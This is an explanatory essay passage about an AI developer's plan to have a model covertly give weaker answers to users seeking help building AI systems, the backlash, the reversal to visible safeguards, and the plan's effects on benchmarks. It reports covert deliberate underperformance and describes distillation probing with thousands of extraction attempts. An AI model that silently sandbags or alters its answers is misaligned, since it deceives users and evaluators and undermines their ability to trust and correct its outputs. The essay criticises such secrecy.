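Anthropic had already tried a similar measure when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to the original wording, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), suspected distillation triggered a visible safeguard, while a hidden one applied to people who asked for help building advanced language models, for example with designing the systems that train them. Some reports, including WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026), wrongly described the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation.

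Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without the user's knowledge. Anthropic planned to do this by rewriting the prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or adding a small trained correction to its parameters. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Anthropic wanted the measure because it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and because a rule in its terms of service would restrain only those willing to obey it.

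Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Part of the anger was about Anthropic withholding help from other AI researchers at all, which an open refusal would also have done.

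The objection to secrecy is that nobody can tell a weak model from a deliberately weakened one. A researcher who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development might have unknowingly published a score that was too low. People comparing the new version with an older one would have had the same problem. The essay on silent safeguards adds that users can't report a mistaken restriction they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost complaints that help it correct its classifiers. Safety researchers, whose work often resembles ordinary model development, wouldn't have known whether to trust the answers.

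Anthropic defended its use of an invisible safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. It said an invisible one could target requests more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

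There is good evidence that copiers probe in this way. According to Anthropic, one developer sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Such a developer can use clear refusals to identify which attempts to discard. But the essay on silent safeguards asks why Anthropic hadn't used secrecy against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger seems greater, if it was so effective.

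Anthropic gave way within two days. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised that users would see the safeguard every time it took effect. According to the revised *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in Anthropic's apps now goes to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen an automatic switch to another model. Anthropic warned that the revised safeguard might block more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers.

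Visible safeguards can still distort a benchmark, but evaluators can allow for them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 93.18 per cent, or 55.56 per cent if refusals counted as failures. On a separate test of practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of those it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent of those that Fable 5's safeguards sent to it. If the safeguards had been hidden, the evaluators would have had only the combined pass rate of 22.0 per cent and no way to explain it.

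The agencies' proposal is narrower than Anthropic's first policy because it covers only suspected copiers. It would still harm customers whom a provider wrongly suspected, and they might build products on the altered answers. A provider could limit the harm by altering answers only when several independent signs point to a copying campaign. But by then it would usually have enough evidence to close the accounts, so the benefit of altering answers instead would depend on how long the copier failed to notice.
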